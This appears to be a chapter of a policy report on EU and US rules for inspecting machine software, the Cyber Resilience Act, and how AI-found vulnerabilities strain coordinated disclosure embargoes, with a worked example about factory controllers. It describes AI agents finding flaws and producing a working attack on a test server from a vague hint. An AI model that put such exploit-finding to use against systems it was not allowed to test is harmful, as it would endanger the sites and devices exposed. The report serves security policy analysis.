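In late 2026, this power has little practical use against the makers of machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include safety components in electricity, gas and water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Until the requirements apply, an authority can hardly show that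 it needs source code to check compliance.

Designs already on sale may be exempt for longer. If a maker has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. An insulin pump that first went on sale in July 2028 could remain exempt for years. A maker might even put off retraining a device's neural network for fear that it would count as a significant change.

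The 2026 regulation gives a stronger power to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, which may order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. The power covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. In the first group, it excludes critical infrastructure and all products listed in the act's Annex I, so it applies to few machines.

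National authorities investigating a machine whose maker used someone else's general-purpose model can ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model if they cannot finish the investigation without it. The office must then supply, within 30 days, the information it considers relevant, according to the text of the act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

### Cars, drones and factory machines

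Many cyber-physical systems fall outside most of the AI Act. Annex I divides products into Section A, where the act's requirements apply, and Section B, where each industry's own laws govern almost everything. Section A still includes medical devices and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, toys and recreational boats. Section B includes cars, tractors, trains and drones. The 2026 regulation also moved machinery, including most industrial robots, from Section A to Section B.

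Article 74 does not apply to Section B products. Instead, the act requires EU lawmakers to consider its requirements when they write rules for each industry. For tractors, new rules about AI safety components must take the high-risk requirements into account, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*. The obligation is firmer for machinery, since the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements it must carry over include quality management, record-keeping and incident reporting, but not Article 74.

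Regulators can still inspect code excluded from the AI Act, because the older laws have their own access rules. The Machinery Regulation lets national authorities request the source code or programming logic of safety software when they need it to check compliance. The EU's 2018 law on approving cars, adopted after the Volkswagen scandal, gives approval authorities access to the software and algorithms they consider necessary. They don't have to exhaust other methods first, so a regulator may find it easier to read a car's braking code than an insulin pump's.

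### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 concerns security more than honesty. It covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network, including industrial controllers and household robots. It excludes cars and medical devices because they have their own rules.

Makers must sell products without known exploitable flaws, provide free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years, and have a policy for coordinated disclosure. They must list the main software components in each product, but can keep the list for the authorities instead of publishing it. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Under the original timetable, makers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product from 11 September 2026. Before the act was passed, security experts objected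 that these warnings would collect information about unrepaired flaws in one place, which attackers might break into.

Volunteers who publish open-source code without a commercial purpose have no duties under the act. Foundations and companies that support open-source projects for commercial use have limited duties, such as keeping a security policy and cooperating with authorities, and they can't be fined. A company that sells a machine containing open-source code is responsible for the whole product. If it finds a flaw in an open-source component, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it has written.

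Under the 2026 regulation, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements generally also counts as meeting the AI Act's security requirements.

### American policy on open code

The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, restricts software by its origin without requiring inspection of the code. From model year 2027, companies may not sell passenger cars in the United States if Chinese- or Russian-controlled firms supplied the software for their external communications or automated driving. The automated-driving restriction covers only systems that can perform the whole driving task, so it does not apply to driver assistance like openpilot's.

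The rule exempts open-source software, which it defines as software whose complete human-readable source code anyone may use, study, change and redistribute. A company loses the exemption if it modifies the code for proprietary purposes and doesn't share the result. A carmaker could therefore use the public version of Baidu's Apollo, but might break the rule if Baidu supplied a private version. Code can qualify even if nobody has read it. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a driving network, because weights are not human-readable source code.

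CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, made an earlier argument for openness in its 2024 *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons*. It distinguished harm that a model's user intends, such as a cyberattack, from harm the user wants to avoid, such as a flaw in a model that helps run critical infrastructure. CISA thought the debate had focused on deliberate abuse and neglected unwanted flaws, which open development could help prevent. If a developer trained a model on public data, or in a way that outsiders could verify, outsiders could look for flaws and backdoors. CISA warned that users who have the weights but not the training data have only a limited ability to do this.

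The agency also reported that security specialists generally thought open security tools help defenders more than attackers, who often get such tools anyway. They based this view on experience with ordinary software, before AI agents could find thousands of flaws.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Even a fully open project usually keeps newly found flaws secret for a while. In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately. The maintainers confirm it, write a fix and may warn a few large users. They then release the fix and announce the flaw on the same day. Until then, everyone involved observes an embargo, an agreement not to discuss the flaw in public.

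A deadline stops the maintainers from delaying indefinitely. The security company depthfirst follows a 90-day standard modelled on Google's, according to its *Our Approach to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Its reports include technical details, a proof of concept and a suggested fix, and a human engineer checks each one before it goes out.

Willison (2026) reproduces the intended timetable for fixing and announcing a group of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Researchers at the security company Wiz found the first flaw with AI models on 19 August 2026, and within two days they had confirmed that attackers could use it to take over sites running popular software. They told the PHP team on 24 August. The team acknowledged the reports four weeks later, on 21 September, and the fix and announcement were set for 21 October, 63 days after the first flaw was found.

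### Why AI makes the secrecy worth less

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues that private reports no longer deserve special treatment. He explains that these reports used to be valuable because researchers knew of flaws that few others could find and kept quiet while the maintainers fixed them. Now maintainers and attackers can both ask an AI model to find the flaws. Maintainers lack time to decide which findings are real, and a stranger's report helps them decide about as little as the model's own output does.

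If several honest researchers find the same flaw within weeks of each other, an attacker may well have found it too. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May 2026 that the Linux kernel's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were using the same tools and reporting the same flaws. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) also reports that the team behind the encryption library OpenSSL went from about nine security messages a month to roughly 70.

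Some maintainers would drop embargoes altogether for flaws found with a language model. A message on a security mailing list, archived by Openwall (2026), proposes treating anything found this way as trivial for others to find. Stanley, who coordinates reports for several large projects, writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that the projects' procedures can barely cope with the number of reports, even though they already limit embargoes to 90 days.

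Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the web library cohttp, reached a similar conclusion after a private report in August 2026. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026), he describes telling an AI agent only the general type of flaw to look for. One of Anthropic's models refused because he was not in the group with special access, but a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek found several related flaws. The agent produced a working attack on a test server in under a minute. When he later posted the proposed fix for public review, requests probing for the same flaw reached his website within about ten minutes.

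The timing suggests that someone's software was watching the repository but doesn't prove it, since automated scanners often try this common type of attack on any website they can find. Madhavapeddy also cites an estimate that attackers now start using a flaw an average of seven days before its patch exists, compared with about 63 days after the patch in 2018 and 2019. That average covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few flaws exploited secretly for months could lower it substantially.

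If attackers can find a flaw unaided, as Valsorda believes, an embargo protects nobody and maintainers may as well work in public. If attackers need a hint, as in Madhavapeddy's case, secrecy still has value but is much easier to lose. An older experiment that Madhavapeddy cites fits the second possibility. An agent using GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of 15 known flaws when given a description of each, but only 7 per cent without one. Current models do far better unaided, so the gap has probably narrowed.

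The system cards in *Blueprints of Trust* can also give attackers hints. Even a card that names a hazard only in general terms may give an attacker's agent all the information it needs, especially if many machines still run the affected version.

### Devices that take months to patch

Valsorda and Madhavapeddy both work on software that users can often update within days. Madhavapeddy points out that open-source maintainers don't control the devices their code ends up in, whereas Google can send fixes directly to its browser's users. A machine may remain vulnerable long after the embargo ends.

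Suppose a library inside a factory controller follows the PHP timetable, with 63 days from discovery to public fix. The controller's maker needs another 30 days to build and test new firmware, and the factory installs it at a shutdown 180 days later. The embargo covers only 23 per cent of the 273 days between discovery and repair. Even if nobody breaks the embargo, the factory remains exposed for seven months after the announcement.

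If attackers had not found the flaw, abandoning the embargo would still make things worse, because they would then know about it for two months before a fix existed. Extending the embargo until the shutdown would require hundreds of people at the library, the manufacturer and the factories to keep a secret for nine months while AI tools searched the same code. The Cyber Resilience Act lets a manufacturer with good reason delay publishing details of a repaired flaw until users have had a chance to install the fix. The delay helps less now that AI agents can compare the old and new firmware.

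The library's maintainers could shorten the delay by telling device makers about a serious flaw during the embargo, so that new firmware is ready on the day of the announcement. In the example, this would save up to 30 of the 273 days. But each company they tell could start a rumour, and many maintainers don't know which machines contain their code.

Warnings to factories raise the same difficulty. An operator told to temporarily block a particular connection can protect a controller months before the fix arrives, but an attacker who sees the warning learns where to look for the flaw. Operators don't need the warning for controllers that were already cut off from the internet.
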